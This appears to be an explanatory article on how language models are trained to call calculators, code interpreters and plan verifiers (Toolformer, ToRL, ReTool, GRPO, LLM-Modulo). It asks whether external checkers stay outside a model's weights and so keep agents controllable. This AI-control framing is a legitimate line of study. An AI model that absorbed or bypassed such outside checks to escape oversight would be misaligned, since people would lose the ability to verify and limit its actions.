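# Training language models to call external checkers: does the checker stay outside, and does that matter for risk?

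## Language models, checkers and three ways to join them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a single digit, and computes how probable each possible next token is. To write an answer, it picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes the probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Training sets the weights, first on very large collections of text and later on narrower tasks, and everything the model has learned is stored in them.

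A checker is a program that computes a value or tests a candidate answer by fixed rules. Calculators are checkers, as are code interpreters, which run a short program and return its output, and proof checkers, which accept a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. People wrote these rules and can inspect them. A language model's weights come from training, and specialists can learn little about what the model will answer by reading them.

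### One product, guessed and computed

A calculator immediately finds that 4,739,268,105 times 8,216,570,943 is 38,940,532,602,629,673,015. A language model that answers straight away has to write the twenty digits from left to right. The digits at either end are fairly easy, because 4.7 times 8.2 roughly gives the leading digits and 5 times 3 gives the final 5. The middle digits are hard. The tenth digit from the right depends on ten products of single digits, which add up to 200, and on a carry of 22, which depends on forty-five more such products. The sum is 222, so the digit is 2. The model must write that digit before any of the digits to its right.

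Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks to multiply four-digit numbers from only the questions and answers. The networks got fewer than 1% right. They learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the middle ones, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. Difficulty also grows quickly with length. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, and found that accuracy often approaches zero once this figure passes 100. For the product above, the figure is 360.

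Wrong guesses tend to look right. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on multiplications of up to three digits by four digits, with no room for written working. In their paper, *Close enough?*, Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. A wrong guess at the ten-digit product might read 38,940,571,602,629,673,015. This differs from the true answer in two digits, an error of about one part in a million that no reader would spot by eye.

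Room for written working changes the picture a great deal. In a multiplication test that counted the first fifteen significant digits, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 14.2% with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Newer models do better still. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, put twenty products of ten-digit numbers to each of several models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all set to reason at length, solved all twenty. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, solved fourteen, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, answering without written reasoning, solved none. (Scores for commercial models need some care, since, as Bai and colleagues remark, such models may be using tools out of sight.)

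So a strong model can often do this multiplication without a calculator, but its answers aren't guaranteed to be right. A model that errs on one product in ten would still get twenty out of twenty right about one time in eight. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, and Mohsenvand found that the wrong answers were complete and in the same form as the correct ones. The calculator is reliable because it applies its rules in the same way to numbers nobody has tried.

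A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer to the question it received. It may still reject correct answers, so a program that rejected everything would be sound but useless. A checker that follows fixed rules is not necessarily sound. In *LLM Mental Math*, the GitHub user sanand0 (2025) asked 67 language models for seven products of increasing length, and later discovered that JavaScript, the language the test was written in, had rounded the expected value of the largest one. A grader that compares digits against a rounded value will reject the exact answer and can accept a wrong one.

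In practice, the most important limit is that a checker answers only the question it received. A calculator given one mistyped digit returns the exact product of the wrong numbers. Mohsenvand trained a small model to hand its sums to an exact arithmetic procedure, and on word problems the model wrote the correct computation 92.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the arithmetic was correct but the answer was wrong.

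### Grading in training, helping at run time

People use checkers with language models at two different times, and the two uses are easy to confuse because both can involve the same program.

During training, a checker can grade the model's answers. The model attempts the ten-digit product, a program compares its final number with the true one, and the model gets a reward if they match. Researchers call this a verifiable reward because an automatic test decides it, without human judgment. Reinforcement learning, a training method, then makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. The model doesn't need to read the grader's output, and the grader doesn't need to be present when a customer later asks for a multiplication.

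At run time, when somebody is using the finished model, a checker helps to produce an answer or to test one. The calculator can do both, by supplying the twenty digits or by comparing the model's twenty digits with its own. Other checkers do only one of these. A proof checker tests a proof that someone else has found, and finding the proof is usually harder.

A developer can use either arrangement without the other. A model may train for months against an automatic grader and then answer users without tools, or it may be given a calculator at run time without ever having trained against one. Many recent systems combine the two. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) starts with models that already reason well in text, partly because they were trained with verifiable rewards, and adds tools for problems that need exact computation or rigorous verification. One of its stated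 aims is to preserve or improve what the model can do without tools, which suggests that training with a tool can affect the model itself.

### The gate, the callable tool and absorption

A gate is a checker that every answer must pass before it leaves the system. The software around the model runs the checker each time, and nothing the model writes can prevent it. Suppose the model gives 38,940,571,602,629,673,015 as the product. The gate multiplies the two numbers, finds a mismatch and holds the answer back. The software may then prompt the model to try again, with or without a description of the error. The user receives a product only if an attempt is correct. The best-known design of this kind is the LLM-Modulo framework, which releases a plan only when every checker of its correctness has approved it (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning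 in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*).

The gate controls errors but doesn't by itself make the model more skilled. If Qwen3.5-0.8B kept failing every ten-digit product, a gate around it would block every answer, and the user would get no answers instead of wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly note that their system inherits its soundness from the checkers, while its completeness, its ability to find an answer where one exists, depends on the model.

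A callable tool is a checker that runs only when the model requests it. The model does this by writing a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, such as "4739268105 * 8216570943" for a calculator. Outside software detects the call, runs the calculator and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, describe this arrangement as a language model paired with a deterministic outside program. They prove that the pair can do more than the model alone, and one step of the proof is that the model can always behave exactly as it did before by never making a call.

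That observation has the opposite implication for reliability. The model "decides" to use the calculator only in the sense that its weights make a call more or less probable, and that probability can be practically zero. In an arithmetic experiment for *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), models could either work out the answer or write a calculator call. A model from Google's Gemma-3 family never called the calculator under the instructions that worked for another family, so the researchers had to write different ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a test environment for this decision. The calculator is always available, and the model must judge which problems, from 20 + 20 to products of eleven- and twelve-digit numbers, it can solve reliably without it.

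When the model does call, the results are often excellent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several leading models of 2025 on additions of up to 100 digits. Every model fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew, except the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could execute code, which usually ran a short script. But a callable tool cannot block the model's output. Suppose the model has drafted the wrong product, calls the calculator and gets 38,940,532,602,629,673,015. That result is only added to the text from which the model continues. The model will probably copy the calculator's number, but it could also keep its draft or misread the result, and the wrong answer would go out.

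Absorption, often called internalization in papers, is the transfer of a tool's ability into the model's weights. At run time, the model writes the right twenty digits without the calculator. There is no separate checker, so nobody decides whether to run one, and nothing outside the model can reject its answer. If the model rechecks its multiplication, it uses the same weights and may repeat the same mistake.

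Bai and colleagues show this kind of absorption on a small scale, with written working in place of a tool. They trained a network on four-digit multiplication with the intermediate steps included, then removed some of the steps in each round of training until only the question and answer remained. The finished network got every product right without writing out any steps, while ordinary training had stayed under 1%. The results with actual tools are less clear. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) studies models that trained with image-processing tools and then had to work without them, and describes the accidental absorption as "real but limited and unstable". *SpatialCLI* (2026) deliberately trains models to absorb tools that help with spatial reasoning, and finds that larger models absorb more.

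Training a network to absorb a calculator pushes it towards the answers the calculator would give on the training problems, but does not copy the calculator's rules into the network. The network may not match the calculator on longer numbers, and it is not automatically sound.

A hybrid system connects a language model at run time to separate programs that do part of the work. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) calls the LLM-Modulo framework hybrid. A monolithic system is a single network that does all the work in its own weights. Gates and callable tools make a system hybrid, and absorption moves it towards the monolithic end. Real systems mix these methods. For example, a model may have absorbed short multiplication, call a calculator for long multiplication, and pass its output through a gate that recomputes everything.

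### Why the checker's place might matter

Most people would be happy with any arrangement that gets a sum on a tax form right. The distinction between arrangements has attracted more attention because of an argument about agents, which are language models that act by running programs, sending messages or operating machines.

According to this argument, language models by themselves make poor agents for long, difficult tasks, which limits the danger they pose as agents. To carry out a plan against obstacles, an agent has to foresee the results of its actions, and on this view language models have no reliable internal model of the world for doing this. They produce plausible plans much as they produce plausible products in multiplication. A capable agent would then need outside programs: planners that search for workable sequences of actions, simulators that predict results, and verifiers that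 catch mistakes. People have to build and connect these programs, and could in principle withhold them, limit them or monitor how an agent uses them.

Kambhampati and colleagues defend the premise most fully. They argue that language models can neither plan nor check their own plans, and that guarantees have to come from outside. Their paper is about planning and has little on catastrophe, so the further claim that needing outside programs makes a model safer needs its own support. The evidence for the premise also comes from models of 2024 and earlier. Long multiplication was a standard example of what language models could not do, but by late 2026 the strongest were getting ten-digit products right in written reasoning.

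Training complicates the argument further. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves suggest that plans approved by the outside verifiers would make good training data. A model trained on enough of these plans, or with enough verifiable rewards, may learn to produce valid plans without the verifier. The reassurance depended on a part outside the model, and that part would then have moved into the weights. When a model is instead trained to call the verifier, it learns when to call it and how to use its output, and the verifier remains a separate program, possibly on someone else's computer. But this training also rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, and a model that can reach them without the verifier has less need to call it.

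This leaves two questions. When a model learns to call a checker, does the checking ability stay outside its weights permanently, or does the model gradually learn to do the checking itself? If the ability stays outside, is the model any less dangerous than one with the same ability in its weights?

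## How training teaches a model to call a checker while it reasons

A model trained to call a calculator may also learn to do the calculator's work. Whether it does depends on what earns a reward in training and which parts of the text the model learns to produce. Most current methods set both through reinforcement learning. Papers often trace these methods to a 2023 system that used no reinforcement learning and treated the tool's replies differently.

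### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) set out to teach a language model to use tools from a handful of human-written examples. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, and a large collection of web pages. The model could call five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system and a translation system. The last two are neural networks themselves and can make the same kinds of mistake as the model that calls them. The calculator handled the four basic operations and rounded results to two decimal places.

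The researchers first had GPT-J insert calls into web pages. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a sensible call would compute 400 / 1400 just before "29%". Software then ran every call and recorded the result, here 0.29. Many of the calls were useless, so the researchers filtered them using the model's own predictions.

The filter works with the loss, a number that is small when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. The researchers kept a call only if

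L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the loss on the next five tokens, with the first weighted most heavily, when the model has already read the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of two losses on the same tokens, one with no call and one with the call but no result. Taking the smaller loss stops a call from passing merely because its question reveals what the text is about. For the calculator, the threshold τ was 0.5, so the result had to make the following tokens about 1.65 times as probable on average.

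The filter tests whether a call's result helps the model predict the text that follows, not whether that text is correct. One page about Venus gave a temperature as 1.47 times what it should be. The call 735 / 499 returned 1.47, lowered the loss by 1.59 and passed. Another page reported that 85 patients (23%) reached a hospital ward alive. The call 85 / 23 returned 3.70, which didn't help predict the rest of the sentence, and it scored slightly below zero. If a page contains a wrong sum, the calculator's correct result doesn't make the wrong number easier to predict, so the call is likely to fail.

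More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on web pages with the useful calls and their results written into them. They named the resulting model Toolformer and tested it on three sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Word problems answered correctly (%) | GPT-J | GPT-J, trained further on the same pages without calls | Toolformer, calls switched off | Toolformer, calls allowed |
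|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 |
| SVAMP | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 29.4 |
| MAWPS | 9.9 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 44.0 |

The two Toolformer columns come from the same weights. A model's tool-free accuracy is its score with its tools switched off, its tool-available accuracy is its score with them switched on, and the tool gap is the difference between the two. Toolformer's tool gap on ASDiv was 25.6 points. With the calculator, it also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times its size and got 14.0% on the same problems.

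Toolformer called the calculator on 97.9% of the problems, but the researchers had made calls more likely. They started one whenever the opening marker was among the model's ten most probable next tokens, not only when it was the most probable. On two other sets of questions, where the useful tools were question answering and search, the ordinary rule produced calls on only 40.3% and 8.5% of the questions, while the looser rule produced them on nearly all. Much of the high call rate came from this setting.

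Toolformer, which accounts of tool training often cite first, uses self-supervised fine-tuning. The training signal comes from existing text, and the model never attempts a problem or has an answer graded during training. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, moved closer to reinforcement learning. They had a model attempt questions with tools, kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer, and trained the model either to imitate those attempts or to prefer a correct attempt with tools over a wrong attempt without them. The model gained 3.7 points on questions about little-known facts, but results elsewhere were mixed, including on grade-school mathematics.

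### Reinforcement learning with an interpreter in the loop

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times with its current weights, and training uses both the failed and the successful attempts to update them. A complete attempt, including any tool calls and their results, is called a rollout. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model alternates between writing text and calling tools before it answers.

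Suppose the problem is the ten-digit product from the previous section. The state is all the text so far, which at the start is only the question and an instruction to combine reasoning with programs. The model acts by writing more text, which may be ordinary reasoning or a short program such as print(4739268105 * 8216570943). Outside software detects the end of a program, pauses the model and runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. The observation is whatever the program printed, here 38940532602629673015, or an error message if the program crashed. The software adds the observation to the text, which becomes the next state. The model then continues, perhaps with another program, until it writes a final answer in an agreed format. A grader compares that answer with the known one and returns the reward.

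Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, write one turn of the loop as three equations:

(rₖ, cₖ) = M(Q ⊕ sₖ₋₁)

oₖ = I(cₖ)

sₖ = sₖ₋₁ ⊕ rₖ ⊕ cₖ ⊕ oₖ

Q is the question, s the state, r a stretch of reasoning, c a program and o its output, and the circled plus sign joins pieces of text. M is the model and I is the interpreter. The model's weights produce the reasoning and the program, and the interpreter produces only the output. A calculator handles most of a multiplication, including the method, whereas a code interpreter exactly executes a method that the model has to write as a program.

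Li, Zou and Liu first tried an interpreter that was not isolated from the training system. A memory error in the model's code could have crashed the whole run, so they replaced the interpreter with a separate sandbox. They return the last line of any error message to the model so that it can repair its code. Expensive processors are idle while they wait for the sandbox. An average training step took 118 seconds without tools, 237 seconds with one call allowed per rollout and 288 seconds with two. The researchers therefore allowed one call in most experiments. After that call, the software ignores further programs and the model has to finish in text.

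ToRL runs a model's code when the model writes a particular marker after it. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* that a model may write good code but omit the marker, so the code never runs. Their software instead runs any complete, well-formed block of code.

### ToRL: starting from a base model

Li, Zou and Liu tested whether tool use would develop from rewards alone. They started with two base models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, one with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion. A base model has had its initial training but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave the models no worked examples of tool use, only a short instruction to combine reasoning with programs.

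They gathered 75,149 problems from several collections of competition mathematics, all with answers that a program could check, and cut these to 28,740 with a balanced spread of difficulty. They left out problems that ask for a proof, since comparing final answers can't grade a proof (a proof checker could, if the model wrote its proofs in a formal language). The model made 16 attempts at each problem, earning +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

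The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 difficult problems for strong high-school students. The 7-billion-parameter model got 43.3%, about 14 points (four problems) more than a model given the same kind of training without a tool. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 26.7%, up to 12 points more than with text-only training. Bai, Min and colleagues later tested the larger model again, averaging over 16 attempts at each problem, and got 37.9%. Li, Zou and Liu report that the larger model averaged 62.1% over five tests, but this looks like a mistake because the five scores in the same row average 56.1%. With the corrected average, the larger model still beats the others in their comparison, but by a smaller margin.

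The models also changed how they used code. In the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing a program rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the programs ran without errors. Early on, the models sometimes gave a final answer and then wrote code to check it, which was too late to help. The share of code that came before the final answer grew during training. Li, Zou and Liu do not report response length, so it is unclear whether code replaced written calculation in ToRL.

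They also tried taking half a point off the reward when a program failed to run. This did not improve accuracy, and they suspect that the penalty encouraged code too simple to solve the problem. Consistent with this, Bai, Min and colleagues found that a program that crashes can still lead to a correct answer, because the model revises its work after seeing the error. Code that runs but contains a logical mistake does more harm, because nothing in the output shows that the model computed the wrong thing.

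In one ToRL rollout late in training, the problem asked which of twelve balls, numbered 1 to 12, a person had taken. The model reasoned in text that three of the balls taken were 2, 10 and 13, although there is no ball 13. It then wrote a program to check. The program returned 3, 10 and 12, and the model changed its answer. People hope for this behaviour from a callable checker, and Li, Zou and Liu gave no reward for it beyond the reward for the right answer. We can't tell from one example how often it happens.

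### ReTool: examples first, then rewards

In *ReTool* (2025), Feng, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance trained their model on examples before reinforcement learning began. They collected written solutions to mathematical problems and used an automatic procedure to replace hand calculations with short programs and their outputs. They discarded any rewritten solution that no longer ended in the correct answer, and trained the model to imitate the rest. The reinforcement stage used the same loop and rewards of +1 and −1 as ToRL. Their main model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion weights and had already learned to follow instructions.

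On AIME 2024, the starting model scored 26.7%. Training on the examples alone raised this to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning with the interpreter then raised it to 67.0%. Reinforcement learning in text only, which also followed training on examples, reached 40.0%. On AIME 2025, the scores were 49.3% with the interpreter and 36.7% without. The model with the interpreter reached its score in 400 training steps, while the text-only model took 1,080. Feng and colleagues averaged each score over 32 runs of the test, so these results are more reliable than ToRL's.

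Training with the interpreter cut the average response from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Length dropped sharply at first, as programs replaced written calculation, and then rose a little as the model began to use more elaborate code. By the end, nearly 98% of responses contained code, the average program was almost five times as long as before the reinforcement stage, and the first program came earlier in the response. The interpreter ran these programs outside the model, but the learned ability to write them was in the model's weights.

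Feng and colleagues give an example from the examination, a problem that asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Before the reinforcement stage, the model worked through pages of remainders and settled on 5624. This number has the required property but is not the greatest, so a checker that tested only divisibility would have accepted it. After the training, the model wrote a program that tried the digits from highest to lowest and found the correct answer, 5694.

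How much the tool adds depends on the model that receives it. Feng and colleagues also used the tool in training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which could already reason at length in text, and it reached 72.5% and 54.3% on the two examinations. *CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.9% and 59.0% for the same starting model with no tool and no further training. The two groups used different settings, including a larger allowance of text in *CoRT*, so a small difference between their scores means little. But the comparison gives no sign that the tool made this stronger model more accurate. The 27-point gain over text-only training was for a model whose written reasoning was much weaker.

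The text-only models trained and took the test without an interpreter, while the ToRL and ReTool models had one both times. A model that does well with an interpreter may only be relying on it, or may also have become better at mathematics. Testing the finished model without the interpreter would separate these possibilities, but the published comparisons for ToRL and ReTool do not include that test.

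### How a reward for answers becomes a habit of calling

The reward in both projects depends only on the final answer. To see how it can affect something as specific as a tool call, it helps to follow the numbers. ToRL used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Researchers still use it for this purpose: *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the same formula to mathematical reasoning with tools. GRPO compares each rollout with other rollouts on the same problem. Rollout i receives an advantage

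Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std

where Rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and the standard deviation (std) come from the rewards of the whole group. Training then makes the tokens of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a limit on how far one update can go.

In four rollouts on the ten-digit product, three work it out by hand and make a mistake, and one calls the interpreter and gets it right. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages, because the division cancels the scale. Some programs divide by three instead of four when they compute the standard deviation, which gives +1.50 and −0.50.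 *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

Every token in the successful rollout receives the same +1.73, including the call. GRPO does not isolate the call's effect, so a pointless remark in the same rollout gets equal credit. Training singles out the call only over many groups, if rollouts with a call are right more often than rollouts without one. In a group that contains both kinds, the advantages of the calling rollouts add up to a positive number exactly when their success rate is higher. If two rollouts call the checker and are both right, and two work by hand and only one is right, each correct rollout receives about +0.58 and the failed one receives −1.73. The total is +1.15 for calling and −1.15 for working by hand.

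Now suppose the model has become good at long multiplication. One rollout calls the interpreter, three work by hand, and all four are right. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all four advantages are zero. The reward on this problem therefore neither encourages nor discourages calling the interpreter. The same happens when all four rollouts are wrong.

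Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model is right nine times out of ten, whether it calls the checker or works by hand, all its attempts will be correct in 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of sixteen. Unanimous groups produce no update. Using recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematical problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Groups with mixed results do produce updates, but if calling and working by hand succeed equally often, each gains or loses credit by luck, and the effects cancel out on average.

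The reward favours calling the tool only while calls lead to better answers. After that, the habit of calling can persist, because the same weights handle all problems and calls may still help on harder ones, or it can drift. Some developers subtract a small amount from the reward for each call, which pushes the model towards working without the tool when answers are equally good with or without a call. In ToRL and ReTool, the problems stayed hard enough for code to keep its advantage, and its use rose throughout training.

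A larger group of attempts is more likely to include a useful call. In ToRL's groups of sixteen, a single correct attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other fifteen gets −0.26. A base model that rarely writes working code can therefore learn a good deal from one correct attempt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO usually needs many more attempts per problem than older methods because the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with the others.

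ReTool used one of those older methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO usually trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will turn out, instead of comparing a group of attempts at the same problem. The advantage reflects whether the attempt did better or worse than predicted. The four-rollout figures don't apply to PPO, but the tendency is similar. Once the second network predicts a correct answer with or without a call, a correct answer gets little advantage in either case.

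### The loss mask

A rollout mixes text that the model wrote with text that the sandbox pasted in. If training treated them alike, it would also adjust how probable the model finds the interpreter's output, and the model would learn to write that output itself. A loss mask prevents this. It is a rule that marks each token as one the model is trained to produce or one it only reads. In simplified form, the update is

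Σₜ mₜ · A · ∇ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier text)

where A is the rollout's advantage and the last factor is the change in the weights that would make the token more probable. The mask m is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for the sandbox's.

In the successful rollout on the ten-digit product, the twenty digits appear first as the program's output, where the mask is 0, and again in the model's final answer, where the mask is 1. By the final answer, the digits are already in the text a few lines above, so the model learns to copy them. Without the mask, the advantage of +1.73 would also make the model more likely to write those digits directly after the program, as if it were the interpreter. Rollouts that ended in a wrong answer would train the model away from program outputs that were correct.

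All four of the reinforcement-learning projects with published recipes describe such a mask. Li, Zou and Liu say it keeps training stable and stops the model from memorizing particular outputs instead of learning general patterns of reasoning. Feng and colleagues use it to keep outside text from disturbing the training, though their description does not separate the reinforcement stage from the earlier stage of training on examples, which also contained interpreter outputs. Bai, Min and colleagues add that tool output varies and reads differently from the model's own reasoning. Li, Tang and colleagues, who trained models with 1.5 billion weights using GRPO, found that the mask made a collapse during training much less likely. All four projects use the mask to improve training, and none gives keeping the checker's ability outside the model for safety as a reason.

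Schick and colleagues, by contrast, describe no mask in Toolformer. They trained the model on the web pages with the standard objective of predicting every next token, including those in the calls and results, so it learned to predict what the calculator would return. Even with calls switched off, it did better on all three sets of word problems than a model trained on the same pages without calls. Schick and colleagues suspect that the many examples of calls and results improved the model's own mathematics. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the results from that of the requests, which also contain useful arithmetic, and the gain on SVAMP was only 1.3 points.

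Masking the interpreter's output blocks the most direct way a tool's ability could enter the weights, but other ways remain. The model still trains on the tokens it writes, which include its calculations in text as well as its programs, so it learns to write better programs. Li, Tang and colleagues noticed that strong reasoning models often do a difficult calculation in text first and use code only to verify it. If the answer is right, training reinforces the calculation along with the call that checked it. A model trained this way gets practice at calculating by itself, even though it never learns from the digits that the interpreter returned.

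### What the laboratories disclose

The evidence so far comes from models of at most 32 billion weights, with recipes that anyone can read. Companies disclose less about the models they sell. In April 2025 OpenAI announced o3 and o4-mini, two models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. It said that it had used reinforcement learning to train both to use tools. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, quotes the announcement as saying that the models learned "to reason about when and how to use tools". According to the OpenAI system card, the safety document released with the models, they use tools inside their chains of thought, for example by running Python to analyse data. OpenAI also said that it had used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as before.

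That establishes the general method, and the loop in ToRL and ReTool is a reasonable guess at what it looked like. It is hard to guess much more. *What to know about o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's new reasoning models* (TechTalks, 2025) noted that OpenAI had given no details of the architecture or training data, beyond the importance of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also does not show the detailed reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so Li, Tang and colleagues could not use it as a source of examples and instead wrote hints into 30 solutions by hand.

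OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are similarly general. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of work on pre-training (the initial training), reinforcement learning and alignment. In the system card, it attributes improvements in the model's alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. An OpenAI page for software developers lists the tools that Astra can call, including a code interpreter and a hosted shell, which runs commands on a remote computer. Under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI has also published *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the types and quantities of data.

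To judge how much of a checker's ability has moved into a model trained to call it, an outsider would want to know whether the training masked tool output, how many rollouts ran without tools, and whether each call reduced the model's reward. None of this can be learned from a list of supported tools or a general reference to reinforcement learning. The most useful figures would be the model's accuracy without tools before and after the training. An outsider who can switch off the tools can measure the accuracy after training, but measuring it before training requires a copy of the model from before it learned to call them.

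## The view that an outside checker keeps the system reliable

People who cannot find out how a company trained its model can still test each answer the model gives. One group of researchers bases its case for reliable systems on this. They think a language model is good at producing candidate answers but poor at judging them, so they want a separate program with fixed rules to test every candidate before anybody relies on it. A pass means the same thing whatever the model learned in training, although the training may change how many candidates pass.

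### Why the model should not check its own work

Kambhampati and colleagues made this argument for automated planning, the study of how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. They write that language models "cannot plan themselves but can play a variety of constructive roles". They report that only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 produced on its own ran without errors and reached the goal.

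Much of Kambhampati and colleagues' evidence comes from Blocks World, a standard exercise in restacking blocks. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 problems and GPT-4o solved 35.5%. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to conventional planning software, both models solved none. The researchers conclude that the models mostly retrieve plans similar to ones they have seen.

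The same group tested whether a model that plans badly could still catch its own mistakes, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The task was graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at verifying colourings than at finding them. When it criticized its own answers and tried again, its results got worse, because it sometimes passed over a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

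Kambhampati and colleagues allow for exceptions. A model might learn to give useful criticism if its training included corrections as well as correct answers. Researchers can also train a model to verify plans if they are willing to give up the guarantee.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes later tests of the group's LLM-Modulo framework. One request was for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. The software put the request into a prompt with lists of flights, restaurants and rooms, and GPT-4o-mini replied with a day-by-day plan in a fixed format. A small program called the format critic checked that the other programs could read the plan, and further critics then compared it with the constraints.

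The critics found two faults. The trip broke the room's minimum-stay rule, and the third day's breakfast was not in the data. Another program, the metacontroller, put both faults into a new prompt along with the rejected plan, and the model tried again. The loop stops when a plan passes every critic. If the rounds run out first, the user gets no plan.

The general design includes "hard" critics, which test correctness, and "soft" critics, which judge matters such as style and may themselves be language models. For classical planning problems, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that tests a plan against a formal description of the available actions and their effects. Experts write that description once per domain, perhaps with a language model's help. The designers keep people out of the repeated prompting, partly because a person who knows the answer can steer the model towards it without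 noticing.

The guarantee follows from two facts. The software releases an answer only if the hard critics accept it, and a sound critic accepts an answer only if it is correct:

released → accepted → correct

This argument does not depend on the model. A program that typed random letters would have the same guarantee, but it would take a very long time to produce a plan that the checker accepts.

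The chance of getting any plan does depend on the model. If the model has a chance p of proposing a correct plan in each round, and the rounds are independent, the loop succeeds within k rounds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p, the chance that a round produces a correct answer, is 10%, ten rounds succeed 65% of the time. When p is 1%, they succeed less than 10% of the time, and when p is zero, more rounds don't help. Kambhampati and colleagues saw this pattern in Blocks World. With VAL as the critic, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds, but it reached only about 10% when the problems used misleading names.

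The guarantee is also only as reliable as the critics. If a critic accepts 2% of wrong answers and the model proposes ten wrong answers in a row, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 18%. More rounds help when the critic is sound, but when it is faulty they also give wrong answers more chances to pass.

### Travel plans and calendars

Gundawar and colleagues tested the loop on four kinds of scheduling problem. In Travel Planner, the model must write a full itinerary like the one above. In Trip Planning it must find a route through three to ten cities, in Meeting Planning a one-day schedule for meeting as many friends as possible, and in Calendar Scheduling a time when everyone is free. They ran three models, with at most ten rounds per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a single direct answer and by the loop. The last column shows how many of the hardest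 problems Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved.

| Domain (problems) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner (180) | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 | 0 → 12 of 60 |
| Trip Planning (1,600) | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 | 8 → 15 of 200 |
| Meeting Planning (1,000) | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 | 11 → 32 of 100 |
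| Calendar Scheduling (1,000) | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 | 68 → 87 of 100 |

Every score rose, but even the best model failed on three quarters of the Travel Planner requests and on 185 of the 200 ten-city trips. If GPT-4o had the same 8.3% chance on every travel request in each of ten independent rounds, the loop would have solved 58% of them. It solved 23.9%, so GPT-4o must have had almost no chance on many requests, even with the critics' feedback.

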